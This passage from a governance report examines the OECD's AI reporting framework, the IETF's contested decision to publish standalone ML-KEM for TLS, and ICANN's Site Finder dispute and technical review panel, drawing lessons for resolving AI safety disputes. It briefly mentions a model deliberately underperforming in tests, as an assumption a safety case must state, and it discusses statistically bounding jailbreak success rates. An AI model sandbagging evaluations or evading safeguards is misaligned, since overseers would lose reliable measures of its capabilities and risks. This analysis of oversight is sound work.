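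Most defenders of the framework don't claim it can catch a dishonest company. Bogen and colleagues argue that filling in the questionnaire can help a company work out who is responsible for what, notice gaps in its safeguards and bring scattered policies together. A company with an established safety programme may benefit simply because its departments have to talk to each other. Reports can also show companies how their competitors handle similar problems, and help the industry agree on the meaning of terms such as "incident".

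Salesforce, an American software company, makes a more commercial argument in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, that the framework can reduce conflicting demands on companies and turn openness into a selling point. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents version 2.0 as a complement to the EU's AI law. But the OECD warns that taking part doesn't count as complying with any other framework, so a company may save some work by reusing its answers and still have to satisfy each regulator separately.

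Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies and four American ones, and then held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, companies wrote for five main audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. A report for a government official would emphasise different things from one for a customer, which helps explain why the first round of reports was hard to compare. The interviews covered only organisations that had chosen to report, so they reveal little about why others did not.

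The Tokyo researchers also proposed ranking or scoring the reports, and met objections. Some of these may have been self-interested, since Bogen and colleagues note that companies may not want comparisons that expose their weaknesses. But there is a good reason to oppose a ranking until someone verifies the companies' answers. It would reward companies for writing well, and one that admitted a problem could finish below one that kept quiet about the same problem.

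The benefits don't seem to have persuaded everyone who knew the framework well. Fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that helped develop it had filed a report by the time of the Brookings study. Some might not have been obvious candidates to report, but others presumably decided it wasn't worth the effort. Bogen and colleagues warn that without evidence of how companies carry out the practices they describe, readers and participants may come to see the reports as paperwork or public relations.

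The OECD wants the framework to make companies' safeguards more transparent and comparable and to spread good practices. It has made them somewhat more transparent, because a customer or researcher can now find dozens of companies' accounts of their safeguards in one place. These accounts were hard to compare under the first version, but the tick-boxes in version 2.0 should help.

Spreading good practices is harder because the OECD would need to know which practices work. If 20 companies report that they check their agents for risks, the OECD can conclude that such checks are common, but not that they prevent harm. The national coordinators for chemicals would not adopt a test just because 20 laboratories reported using it.

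The G7 never asked the framework to settle disputes, so its inability to do so doesn't make it a failure. It could still help a body that did have that job. Once a developer has published a specific description of its testing, it can't easily deny having made the claim, and an evaluator can point to the exact sentence in dispute. For that purpose, a short answer in the report itself would be more useful than a long one on a web page that the developer can rewrite.

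## Rough consensus and appeals at the IETF

Unlike the Hiroshima framework, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a rule for making decisions, named people who apply it, and a four-level appeals process. Anyone can take part in a working group by joining its mailing list. Participants speak for themselves rather than for their employers, and governments have no reserved seats (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026).

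In April 2025 the IETF began applying this system to an unusually bitter dispute about how to protect web traffic from quantum computers. No experiment could settle the dispute, and the most persistent objector accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of trying to buy the result.

### How the IETF decides

A working group discusses a draft in public. Its chairs judge whether the group wants to work on the draft (an adoption call) and later whether the draft is ready to publish (a last call). The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) then invites comments from the whole IETF and approves the draft or sends it back. Most IESG members are area directors, who each oversee the working groups in a field such as security and appoint their chairs. An approved draft becomes an RFC, short for Request for Comments.

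Pete Resnick's RFC 7282 (2014) explains how chairs should judge rough consensus without counting supporters. If one engineer points out that a protocol will fail on slow connections, the group has to fix the problem or explain why the failure is acceptable. The chairs can then declare rough consensus even if the engineer still objects.

Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against may not be rough consensus if the five have raised a valid objection that nobody has addressed. Five in favour and a hundred against may be rough consensus, for instance if somebody recruited the hundred and they have no technical argument to add.

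RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 rulebook, sets out the appeals process. Someone who disagrees with a working group first raises it with the chairs, then the area director, then the IESG, and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee. They can complain that the group didn't adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to put its work in "significant jeopardy". The IAB's decision is final on both. The OECD's complaints system is much narrower, because the losing party can only challenge how a National Contact Point handled the case.

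A nominating committee chooses the members of the IESG and the IAB. The IETF draws the committee's ten voting members at random from recent participants who volunteer. No more than two can have the same employer, however many volunteers that employer supplies.

Random selection does not spread the technical work as widely. Bucknall and colleagues report disagreement about how open the IETF is in practice, and the records of the quantum dispute partly support those who doubt its openness. The dispute is about Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Deirdre Connolly, who wrote the contested draft, is one of the TLS group's three chairs, although she stepped aside from chairing decisions about it. Joseph Salowey, another chair, judged whether the group had reached consensus and also prepared both this draft and its main alternative for the IESG. Eric Rescorla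 wrote *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018) and its 2026 revision, and he also reviewed Connolly's draft.

Few people know enough to do this work, so some overlap is unavoidable. But with this overlap, the IETF can still depend on a few individuals for its documents even if it prevents any one company from choosing its leaders.

### The case for a second lock

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use TLS to agree on a secret key, which encrypts everything they send. They have usually done this with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Cryptographers designed a newer method, ML-KEM, to prevent this, and NIST adopted it in August 2024 after a long public competition.

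A hybrid uses both methods and mixes the results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. The draft *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies how to use ML-KEM alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that by 2040 there is a 5% chance that someone has broken ML-KEM and a 60% chance that someone has a large quantum computer. An attacker with every available tool would then have a 5% chance of being able to read traffic protected by ML-KEM alone. If the two events are independent, the chance for a hybrid of ML-KEM and the older method is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. The argument depends partly on timing because the older method helps only against attackers without a quantum computer. The hybrid's advantage therefore shrinks to zero as the chance that someone has a large quantum computer approaches 100%.

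The objectors don't claim that anyone has broken ML-KEM. Their best example is SIKE, another method that was supposed to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), estimates that a 2019 experiment used SIKE on tens of millions of real connections. Researchers broke SIKE in 2022, and a later attack on some of its larger keys took 11 seconds. The users' data stayed safe from the attack only because the experiment had kept the elliptic-curve layer.

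Bernstein adds that researchers have broken 48% of the 69 methods in the first round of NIST's competition. This figure probably overstates the danger to ML-KEM, which survived the scrutiny that eliminated many of its rivals, although SIKE also looked sound until somebody found an attack.

In June, Bernstein (2026) put more weight on programming errors. He predicts from the size of the code that errors in software for ML-DSA, a related method for digital signatures, will leave millions of TLS keys breakable in 2027. He expects fewer errors in each ML-KEM program but many more keys at risk. With a hybrid, an attacker who exploited such an error would still have to break the older layer. His published calculation covers ML-DSA, and he only sketches the argument for ML-KEM. Still, the prediction is factual, and security records could confirm or refute it within a few years.

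For most users, a hybrid adds very little data. At the most common strength, it increases the key material a browser sends from 1,184 bytes to 1,216. But John Mattsson, who works on telecoms networks, wrote on the IETF TLS mailing list (2025) that some older network equipment drops a connection if its opening message doesn't fit in one packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM needs only 800 bytes and fits. A hybrid based on it would need 832 and would also fit, but the group hadn't specified one, which is partly why Mattsson needed ML-KEM alone. He wrote that he would have argued harder for that hybrid if he had understood the problem at the time.

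Other supporters want ML-KEM alone because their customers' security rules call for it, or because they expect to drop the older method eventually and would rather not upgrade their systems twice. They also argue that one method is simpler to maintain than two. Andrey Jivsov, an opponent, replied that software already has to support the hybrid, so adding another option makes the software more complicated.

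### Four calls in fifteen months

The TLS group adopted a draft on hybrids in March 2025, and nobody disputed that decision. On 1 April the chairs asked whether to adopt Connolly's draft too, and on 15 April they announced that the group had agreed. Paul Wouters, a security area director, later reviewed the chairs' decision on the IETF TLS mailing list (2025) and counted 23 people in favour, six against and one ambivalent.

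Bernstein counted 22 in favour, two of them with conditions, and seven against. Wouters's count differs because Wouters included Connolly herself and classed one reluctant participant as ambivalent. Support was about three-quarters either way, and Bernstein and Wouters disagreed mainly about whether that was enough. Bernstein thinks consensus also requires a group to try to resolve each objection and record why it overruled any that remained.

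Wouters gave his reasons for overruling the objections only in November. He said that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM, and that the IETF could hardly reject a method for lacking a second layer when it still allowed elliptic-curve cryptography on its own. NIST's competition had been public, and other governments relied on its results. Some customers would use ML-KEM alone whatever the IETF did, and publishing a document would at least let the IETF warn them. Wouters concluded that the objections seemed to rest on "personal opinions of risk and trust".

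That fairly describes a threshold dispute, but it applies equally to the supporters, whose view that the extra risk was acceptable was also an opinion.

The chairs held the first last call in November 2025 and told the group in December that there was no consensus to publish the draft "as is". The largest group of participants wanted to publish it unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal number didn't want it published at all. The main complaint was that the draft didn't explain why someone might prefer a hybrid. Rough consensus worked well here, because the draft would have gone forward without that explanation if the largest group had prevailed.

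The second last call ran from 12 to 27 February 2026 and asked whether new text had fixed the problem. One participant wanted the chairs to record a blocking objection, and another replied on the IETF TLS mailing list (2026), "Rough consensus is not veto-based." The draft still did not move forward.

Meanwhile, the IESG (2026) had approved the hybrids on 11 February. The public registry of TLS methods has a "Recommended" column, and the group could not agree on which hybrids should get a Y (yes), so at first they all got an N. In *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3*, the IESG explains that it repeated the whole approval process just to change one hybrid's mark to Y. It gave the second approval in June, according to the IETF's records (2026).

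With a hybrid now officially recommended, the chairs held a third last call on ML-KEM alone from 24 June to 8 July. In the *WG Last Call* (2026) they asked, "Should the working group publish a document specifying stand alone ML-KEM?" If the answer was no, the group would drop the draft. They asked people to state a position without repeating the arguments. Bernstein objected that IETF rules require groups to resolve disagreements through discussion, and that chairs have no authority to cut that discussion short.

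He had also complained that each new call forced opponents to repeat their objections. Supporters could try again after failing twice, so opponents had to win every time. However, the draft improved between calls, and the chairs had promised that another failure would be final.

On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited comments from the wider IETF until 13 August, and the IESG then approved the draft. By 12 October, a little over 18 months after the adoption call began, the draft was waiting for final editing.

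The day before comments closed, Melnikov, a volunteer from the IETF's security directorate, rated the draft "Ready" in his *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review* (2026). He wrote that he was not a cryptographer and so "can't judge how secure is ML-KEM", and he hadn't followed the group's debate either. The IETF had in effect left the question of ML-KEM's security to NIST and published research. That is reasonable, since NIST's competition examined ML-KEM for years, but it means the IETF never settled the factual question that worried the objectors most.

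### What "N" means

The approved draft marks all three versions of ML-KEM with an N. Under the definition that the chairs agreed to add after the third call, N means that the IETF "has made no statement about the suitability" of a method. It doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed. Participants often describe the mark as "not recommended", which sounds like advice against using ML-KEM alone, but formally the IETF gives no advice.

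Viktor Dukhovni, a supporter, argued in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026) that publication only provides a stable specification for people who choose this option. Other standards bodies wanted one. O-RAN (mobile networks) and IEEE 802.11 (Wi-Fi) formally supported publication, and 3GPP (mobile networks) asked for documents it could cite. The option already had a number in the TLS registry and some software supported it, so it would have remained available without publication.

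The cryptographer Tanja Lange, another opponent, expected readers to treat any RFC as an endorsement. RFCs from working groups carry a standard notice that they represent the consensus of the IETF community, and few purchasing managers will look up a column in a registry. In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), the security consultant Marin Ivezic agrees that buyers tend to stop reading at "RFC". Nobody seems to have asked any buyers, although a small survey could have tested the claim cheaply.

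The compromise resembles the OECD's 1997 guidelines on encryption, which also allowed both disputed policies. The IETF went further by recommending one of the two options, marking a hybrid Y and ML-KEM alone N. A body judging an AI model could likewise publish several test methods and recommend one. This approach would be harder to apply to the decision to release a model, because calling the release optional would do little for people who think the model is too dangerous.

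### "Roughly 7/10"

In July Salowey acknowledged that more people had supported publication than opposed it, but said that counts alone don't establish rough consensus. He added that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who were already participants or had demonstrated expertise.

Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's work on post-quantum cryptography, asked within hours for the numbers and the method behind the decision. According to Ivezic, Salowey replied that the mail was public, that rough consensus has no fixed threshold, and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

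The chairs had good reason to discount some responses. On 2 July Andrew Lee had written to an outside cryptography mailing list under the same heading that Dukhovni used in his reply. Lee (2026) set out the case against the draft and told readers, "The vote closes July 8." There was no vote, but a chair who counted every email would have rewarded whichever side recruited more people, a problem RFC 7282 warns about.

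Newcomers can also be experts. In March a cryptographer who had worked on standardising ML-KEM at NIST wrote to the IETF TLS mailing list to support the draft and apologised for arriving late. Ignoring him because he was new would have been silly. The chairs therefore had to decide who counted as an expert, and outsiders can't check how they did it.

Wouters had been more open in November 2025, when he listed all 30 participants in the adoption call by name, with each one's position on adoption. Readers can therefore test some of the complaints about the call. Bernstein identifies three of the supporters as employees of the NSA, NIST and Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Without them, 20 people supported adoption, six opposed it and one was ambivalent. Support would still have been 74%, so government employees did not swing the decision by numbers alone. Nobody can do the same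 calculation for "roughly 7/10" without knowing whom the chairs included.

The chairs may have wanted to avoid publicly ranking their colleagues by expertise. They could still have listed the main objections and explained why each failed, which RFC 7282 treats as more important than the numbers. Lange had written on 6 July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction and then refusing to explain it, and he is probably right on both points.

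Bernstein's accusation about the NSA is harder to assess. He quotes an engineer at Cisco, the network equipment company, who wrote that Cisco would implement ML-KEM alone because "that's what they're willing to buy". Bernstein infers that "they" means the NSA, whose rules govern cryptography purchases for the American military. He also quotes an NSA employee who said the agency was looking for products that use ML-KEM alone. But Bernstein also points out that official NSA guidance allows hybrids in some circumstances.

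This is decent evidence that the NSA's preferences created some of the demand, but not that the NSA can break ML-KEM. It also shows a weakness in treating every participant as an individual, because an engineer whose employer expects to win a contract can take part on the same terms as one with nothing to gain. An AI body run this way would have the same problem with evaluators who hope for future work from a developer.

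### What happened to the appeals

Bernstein first challenged the adoption decision on 18 April 2025, and the chairs rejected his complaint a week later. He gives the rest of the history in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026). He complained to the area directors in June, but Wouters declined to consider the substance, so he appealed to the IESG in August. On 1 October the IESG told him to file a valid complaint with the area directors, partly because of one paragraph, which he removed. Wouters rejected the new version because it didn't follow a format from an IESG statement dated 1 October. Bernstein revised the complaint again, Wouters refused again, and Bernstein returned to the IESG.

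On 1 November the IESG decided that his complaints did raise the unresolved question of whether the chairs had been right to call rough consensus, and it told Wouters to investigate. The same day, Wouters answered that the chairs had been right.

Bernstein waited 197 days for a reasoned answer, and it came from an official who had already said there was "clearly consensus". After the July 2026 incident, Anthropic released newer models in less than 197 days, so if an AI appeals process were as slow as the IETF's, developers would often have replaced the disputed models before a ruling.

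This is one side's account, and Bernstein was difficult to deal with. He accused officials of issuing "fake claims of consensus", and in October the chairs moderated his messages for 30 days for what they called disruptive behaviour. But a fair appeals process must also work for difficult people, who are the most likely to appeal. The IESG could have given the question to someone other than Wouters when Bernstein appealed in August 2025, which would probably have avoided the later argument about formatting.

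The group kept working on the draft in the meantime. The first last call opened four days after Wouters's answer, while another complaint from Bernstein was before the IAB. The IAB answered one of Bernstein's appeals in January 2026 and denied another on 30 June. Some opponents accepted the result. One who had argued against adoption wrote to the IETF TLS mailing list (2026) that publication could not be "held up by a desire for a different outcome to the adoption call".

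These appeals were mostly about whether the chairs had followed the rules. In June 2026 Bernstein appealed on the other ground, a technical mistake that puts the group's work in jeopardy, but that appeal was against the draft on ML-DSA signatures. Nobody had appealed against the July decision on ML-KEM by 1 August. The dispute therefore provides little evidence of how well the IAB would judge a purely technical question.

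### When researchers could demonstrate the flaw

The same working group had an easier time with security when it developed TLS 1.3, because academics analysed the drafts before publication. In 2016 Cas Cremers and three colleagues built a mathematical model of an early draft and used software to search it for attacks. They found one in a proposed feature that let a user prove their identity partway through a connection. A malicious server could pass the user's signature on to an honest server and impersonate the user. The group changed what the user signs, which stopped the attack, and published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. The group didn't have to count supporters to decide whether the attack was real, because anyone who doubted it could work through it.

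Formal analysis was less decisive for ML-KEM. The older method is symmetric, since each side combines its own secret with the other's public key and both get the same result. In ML-KEM, one side creates a secret and encrypts it with the other side's public key. Critics submitted a draft to the IETF pointing out that existing computer-checked proofs of TLS relied on the older method's symmetry, and they asked for new proofs. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had pressed for this work, later said that changes to the ML-KEM draft had resolved his technical objections, but he gave no opinion on whether to publish it.

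The researcher Nadim Kobeissi built one of the new models. In the final draft, Connolly cites his paper as evidence that TLS keeps its security properties if ML-KEM replaces the older method. Kobeissi nevertheless opposed publication, because a hybrid stays secure if either of its parts fails, while ML-KEM alone has no second part to protect the connection. Both positions are consistent with the analysis, which shows that the connection is secure if ML-KEM is. The two sides disagree about how far to rely on ML-KEM being secure.

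The group also once turned down a proposal, and its supporters then took it elsewhere. Banks and other large organisations wanted to inspect encrypted traffic inside their own data centres, for example to find faults or fraud. TLS 1.3 makes this harder because servers normally create a new key for every connection. A 2017 proposal would have let a server reuse a key and give a copy to monitoring equipment. Critics feared that governments or criminals could also get the copy. Participants at a meeting in London in March 2018 were split, the chairs found no consensus, and the group did not adopt the proposal.

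ETSI, a European standards body, published a version later that year under the name eTLS. The IETF objected to the name, and ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security. The IETF protected the TLS name but could not stop companies from using the technique. A frontier developer that lost a ruling from one voluntary body could likewise seek a more favorable ruling from another, unless customers or regulators cared which body had approved its model.

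Frontier developers already have their own standards organisation for AI agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to software tools, in November 2024. A year later it handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. MCP spread to about 70,000 potential servers within 15 months, less time than the IETF took to approve Connolly's nine-page document.

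Bucknall and colleagues criticise the governance of agent protocols for concentrating power in a few people and companies, and they prefer the IETF's formal accountability, at least in principle. They also warn that security is difficult to add later, as the internet's designers learned after a self-copying program disabled more than 6,000 computers in 1988. A foundation that borrowed the IETF's appeals process could improve it by sending each appeal to someone who had not already taken a side and setting a deadline for the answer.

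### What could replace running code

In 1992 the computer scientist David Clark summed up the IETF's beliefs as "rough consensus and running code". Engineers had to show a working version of a protocol, which ended many arguments about whether it would work. The IETF's main rival in the 1980s, a project called OSI, tried to finish its specifications before implementing them. OSI was meant to replace the internet protocols, but by the early 1990s many of its committees were using those protocols to organise their work by email.

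Running code is much weaker evidence of security. SIKE ran on tens of millions of connections before anyone discovered how to break it. Connections between browsers and servers using ML-KEM alone have shown that the method works, but they would succeed even if a spy could read the traffic. Similarly, serving millions of customers without trouble shows that a model is useful, but its developer may still not know whether it would help someone attack a hospital.

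A working attack is the closest equivalent in a safety dispute. If an evaluator says that a jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards, a panel can run it to check. This works much better for proving that a model is unsafe than for proving that it is safe. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so they can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But that rate applies only to the testers' own methods, and a more skilled attacker might succeed on the first try.

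Cryptographers reduce this problem by publishing a method in full and letting everyone attack it for years, which is how ML-KEM gained much of its reputation. AI developers can do part of this by paying outsiders to attack their models and publishing the results, but they usually release a new model long before outsiders have spent years on the old one. Publishing a successful attack may also be dangerous if it shows people how to get a model's help with a weapon.

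Conditional proofs may be a better example to follow. Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, but a developer can state what its safety case assumes, such as that the model didn't deliberately underperform in tests, or that real attackers won't have more computing power than the testers did. A panel could ask the evaluator which assumptions it rejects and examine only those. Kobeissi and Connolly's supporters identified their points of disagreement without a panel, which narrowed the dispute to how much to trust ML-KEM.

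Someone would still have to do the analysis. In June 2026, a participant on the IETF TLS mailing list noted that access to formal analysis is scarce and suggested that this might be why chairs hesitate to ask for it. TLS is also far simpler than a frontier model, and researchers have spent decades learning to reason about protocols like it. An AI body that relied on unpaid volunteers, as the IETF largely does, would probably end up with reviewers in Melnikov's position, able to judge whether a safety case is clearly written but not whether its main assumption is true.

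## Technical panels and independent review at ICANN

The IETF can decline to publish a document, but it can't stop companies from using the technology the document describes. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names, has more power because some companies can't operate without a contract from it. Every generic ending, such as .com or .org, has a registry, which keeps the master list of names under that ending. A registry that breaks its contract can lose the ending.

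ICANN also has a procedure closer to adjudication than most of what the OECD and the IETF offer. It can refer a registry's proposed service to a panel of up to five experts, who have 45 days to judge whether the service would endanger the internet. ICANN created the panel after a bitter fight with VeriSign, the registry for .com and .net.

### Who decides

ICANN's board of directors makes the final decisions. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy for generic domain endings through negotiation among registries, registrars (which sell names to the public), other businesses and non-commercial groups. Governments advise the board through their own committee, and another committee represents individual internet users, but trade unions have no reserved seats.

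The board gets technical advice from the Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC), which had about 20 members at the time of the VeriSign dispute. *Wild Card Report* (Crocker, 2004) describes the members as unpaid volunteers who serve as individuals and don't speak for ICANN. Steve Crocker, who chaired the committee, also stressed that it was not a judicial or enforcement body.

ICANN can enforce its policies because registries agree in advance, by contract, to follow those that the GNSO develops and the board adopts. A registry that opposes a rule and loses must still obey it, whereas a government at the OECD could block the rule and a company at the IETF could ignore it.

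### The fight over Site Finder

When someone types a web address, the browser asks the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, where to find the site. For a misspelt .com name, the DNS used to return an error meaning the name did not exist. On 15 September 2003 VeriSign began returning the address of its own search page instead. It did this with a wildcard, an entry that matches every name not otherwise listed. The page, called Site Finder, suggested other addresses. It also carried advertisements, according to techpartner.news' *VeriSign to control ".com" domain until 2012*.

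The DNS doesn't distinguish between browsers and mail servers, so the change affected every program that looked up a .com or .net name. Associated Press' *ICANN Threatens Lawsuit Over VeriSign Search Service* (2003) reported that spam filters that depended on the old error stopped working properly, as did some networked printers. Mail to misspelt addresses went to VeriSign's server. The Berkman Center's *Technical Responses to Unilateral Internet Authority* describes how network operators patched their systems to block Site Finder, and the SSAC later found that some of these fixes did further damage.

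ICANN asked VeriSign on 19 September to suspend the service voluntarily, and VeriSign refused two days later. ICANN's *Advisory Concerning Demand to Remove VeriSign's Wildcard* (2003) lists complaints from the registries for .org, Australia and France, among many others. In *Letter from Paul Twomey to Russell Lewis* (2003), sent on 3 October, ICANN's president accused VeriSign of breaching its contracts and gave it until six o'clock the next evening to restore the old error. ICANN could fine VeriSign up to $100,000 or take away .com and .net.

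VeriSign gave in 19 days after the launch because of ICANN's contracts, before anyone had finished investigating the facts. In a statement forwarded by Broitman (2003), in *FW*, VeriSign complained that ICANN had acted "without so much as a hearing", which was a fair description. The SSAC had published a short opinion against Site Finder on 22 September, but its public meeting was still four days away when ICANN sent the letter, and its full report came out nine months later.

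According to Crocker's *The Site Finder Report*, the SSAC eventually concluded in July 2004 that Site Finder "did not have network-shattering effects", but that it broke working services and left other people to pay for the repairs. The committee also found that VeriSign had introduced it abruptly, without the public testing that engineers expect for a change to a core system. It recommended that registries stop using wildcards in large public domains.

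VeriSign (2004) replied by criticising both the SSAC's evidence and its members. ICANN had asked for quantitative evidence, but the SSAC conceded that it offered no measurements of the size of the effects. A committee draft from four days after Site Finder's launch already contained conclusions, but its analysis section held only a request that members "please dump stuff into this section". One member, Paul Vixie, ran an organisation that competed with VeriSign and had released software to block Site Finder. He had not stepped aside, although the committee's two members from VeriSign had done so because of their conflict of interest.

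These complaints about procedure are strong, but VeriSign's evidence in favour of Site Finder is weaker. It reported that 84% of people who tried the service preferred it to an error message, but a browser add-on could have given them the same help without changing the DNS for everybody else. VeriSign also calculated that people browsing the web generated 69% of Site Finder's traffic, which means nearly a third came from other sources.

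The two sides agreed on more facts than their language suggested. Both accepted that the internet had kept working and that the written specifications allowed wildcards. They mainly had a threshold dispute about whether broken spam filters and extra work for third parties were serious enough to count as instability. Better measurements would have helped, but somebody would still have needed to decide how much disruption a more useful error page could justify.

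VeriSign sued ICANN in February 2004, accusing it of breaking competition law and their contract. According to ICANN's list of court papers, a federal judge dismissed the competition claim that August, and VeriSign filed a new suit in a California court the next day. ICANN's board approved a settlement by majority vote on 28 February 2006 (ICANN (2006)), subject to the US Commerce Department's consent. VeriSign kept .com until 2012. InternetNews' *VeriSign, ICANN Settle Dispute* explains that in return VeriSign agreed to take new services through ICANN before launching them and to use arbitration for future disputes over .com. No court decided whether Site Finder had been harmful.

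### A panel with a definition and a deadline

In his letter, Twomey conceded that registries needed a predictable way to get new services approved, and he asked the GNSO to propose one by January 2004. The Internet Governance Project suggested that people who knew the history could call the resulting policy the "Sitefinder-catcher". The board adopted the policy in November 2005, and it took effect in August 2006, nearly three years after the letter.

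A registry now has to apply before it launches a new service. ICANN's staff have 15 days to decide whether the service might cause significant problems. If they suspect a technical problem, they refer the service to the Registry Services Technical Evaluation Panel (RSTEP). The panel reports within 45 days, and the board then has 30 days to decide.

The membership rules address several of VeriSign's complaints about the SSAC. Under ICANN's *Registry Services Technical Evaluation Panel* (2012), the registries and ICANN must both accept the panel's chair, who recruits a standing group of 20 experts and picks no more than five for each case. Nobody with an existing competitive, financial or legal conflict can take part, but the rule doesn't exclude an expert who worked for the registry last year or hopes to next year. Bak-Coleman found much the same gap in the AI Evaluator Forum's independence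 standard.

A stricter rule might have left too few people to choose from. By 2012 the standing group included Mark Kosters, one of the two VeriSign employees who had stepped aside from the SSAC's investigation, and Mike St. Johns, whose SSAC appointment VeriSign had called improper. Both had the right expertise, and the field was too small for ICANN to find 20 qualified people with no history in such disputes.

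RSTEP also gets a much narrower question than the SSAC had. It must decide whether the service creates "a reasonable risk of a meaningful adverse effect" on security or stability, both of which the policy defines. A service affects security if, for example, it lets somebody read or alter registry data without permission. It affects stability if it violates a recognised technical standard, such as one from the IETF, or if it makes the responses that other systems receive slower, less consistent or less coherent. Because of this second stability condition, a service like Site Finder can comply with every written standard and still fail. "Reasonable" and "meaningful" remain matters of judgment, so the panel must decide whether the risk is serious enough as well as what the facts are.

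### Tralliance asks for a wildcard

The first case closely resembled Site Finder. Tralliance, the registry for .travel, wanted a wildcard that would send people who typed an unregistered .travel name to a travel search page. ICANN posted the proposal on 13 September 2006 and referred it to RSTEP five days later.

Having learned from VeriSign's mistakes, Tralliance planned to switch the wildcard on for one hour, study the effects, and then try longer periods up to a full day before making it permanent. Its server would accept only web traffic, so misaddressed mail would fail. Tralliance would also publish the server's address, which would let spam filters recognise names that didn't really exist.

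ICANN's *Report on Internet Security and Stability Implications* (2006) contains the panel's reasoning. The five members included Paul Mockapetris, who designed the DNS. They held ten conference calls, questioned Tralliance on one call, consulted outside experts and read 14 substantive public comments. Unlike the SSAC in September 2003, they also had a full record of what happened when a much larger registry tried the same thing.

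The panel accepted that the service would work as Tralliance described, but it rejected the safeguards. Some mail servers would keep trying to deliver a misaddressed message, perhaps for days, before telling the sender. Publishing the server's address would help only if administrators worldwide reconfigured their systems, and they would have to do so again for every other registry that added a wildcard. Tralliance could also have given travellers nearly the same benefit through a browser feature, without affecting mail and other services.

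Tralliance's best argument was that .travel was tiny. The panel replied that if ICANN approved this wildcard, other registries would expect the same treatment, and the problems would grow with each new wildcard. It added that nobody could anticipate every side effect without testing "basically every application on the Internet". The panel acknowledged that the wildcard would "not destroy the Internet", but found a reasonable risk of a meaningful adverse effect.

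The panel delivered its report on 2 November, the deadline, and stressed that it was not recommending a decision. The board rejected the proposal on 22 November by 11 votes to none (ICANN's *Review of .TRAVEL Wildcard Proposal* (2006)), while the report was still open for public comment. The case took 70 days. Nobody ran the one-hour trials, so the panel's prediction for .travel itself remains untested, but Site Finder had already shown most of the effects the panel described. ICANN later banned wildcards in its standard contract for new generic top-level domains.

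### How often the panel has sat

RSTEP has rarely been used. ICANN's *Summary Analysis of RSEP Requests* (2016) counts 238 published requests up to March 2016. ICANN referred four of these (1.7%) to the panel, and the board approved three and refused one. Most requests were routine, and 178 of them concerned names in other scripts or the release of reserved names.

The approvals suggest that the panel doesn't automatically side with critics. In late 2006 it examined a plan to release two-character names under .name. Davies (2006), in *Result of ICANN study of &lt;tld&gt;.&lt;tld&gt;*, quotes its finding that the plan created no reasonable risk. In 2008 the registry for .org wanted to introduce DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS answers so that computers can detect forgeries. According to ICANN's *Approval of PIR Request to Implement DNSSEC in .ORG* (2008), the panel found a risk,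 but one the registry could control through steps it had promised or ICANN could require. The board approved the proposal. An AI panel could likewise rule that a model is acceptable only with a particular safeguard.

ICANN's *Processus RSEP* lists about 760 requests up to 2026 and marks only one, Tralliance's, "Not Approved". That count understates how often registries fail to get their way, because several withdrew requests after criticism. VeriSign, for example, dropped a proposed policy against abusive domains in 2011. Other registries presumably never made requests they expected ICANN to refuse. The panel had only four known cases in its first decade, which is little evidence of how it would handle a steady flow of hard ones.

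### Would .corp and .home break private networks?

ICANN faced a harder technical question when it decided to create hundreds of new domain name endings. Many companies had given their internal computers names ending in .corp, and some home routers used .home, because neither ending existed on the public internet. When a laptop left the office, it might look up an internal server in the public DNS and get a harmless error. If somebody bought .corp, the laptop might instead connect to a stranger's computer and try to log in, a problem engineers call a name collision.

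Both sides had money at stake. ICANN received 1,930 applications in 2012, each with a fee of $185,000, and the applicants wanted to start selling names. VeriSign, which published some of the most prominent warnings, would face new competitors to .com. Its motives were mixed, though, because it had also applied for domain endings of its own and supplied technical services to many other applicants.

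One easily demonstrated danger came from certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a website's identity. They had been issuing certificates for internal names without checking who owned them, so somebody could obtain one before a domain ending went public and later use it to impersonate a real site. The SSAC warned the authorities privately in early 2013, and their industry body changed its rules within weeks.

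The wider risk was much harder to measure. ICANN hired Interisle, the consulting firm of RSTEP's chair, Lyman Chapin, to study it. In August 2013 Interisle published an analysis of roughly two days of traffic to the root servers, which sit at the top of the DNS. It found hundreds of millions of requests for names under .home and more than 100 million under .corp, far more than for any other proposed ending. ICANN's staff classed those two as high risk and about 80% of the proposed endings as low risk, and wanted more study of the rest.

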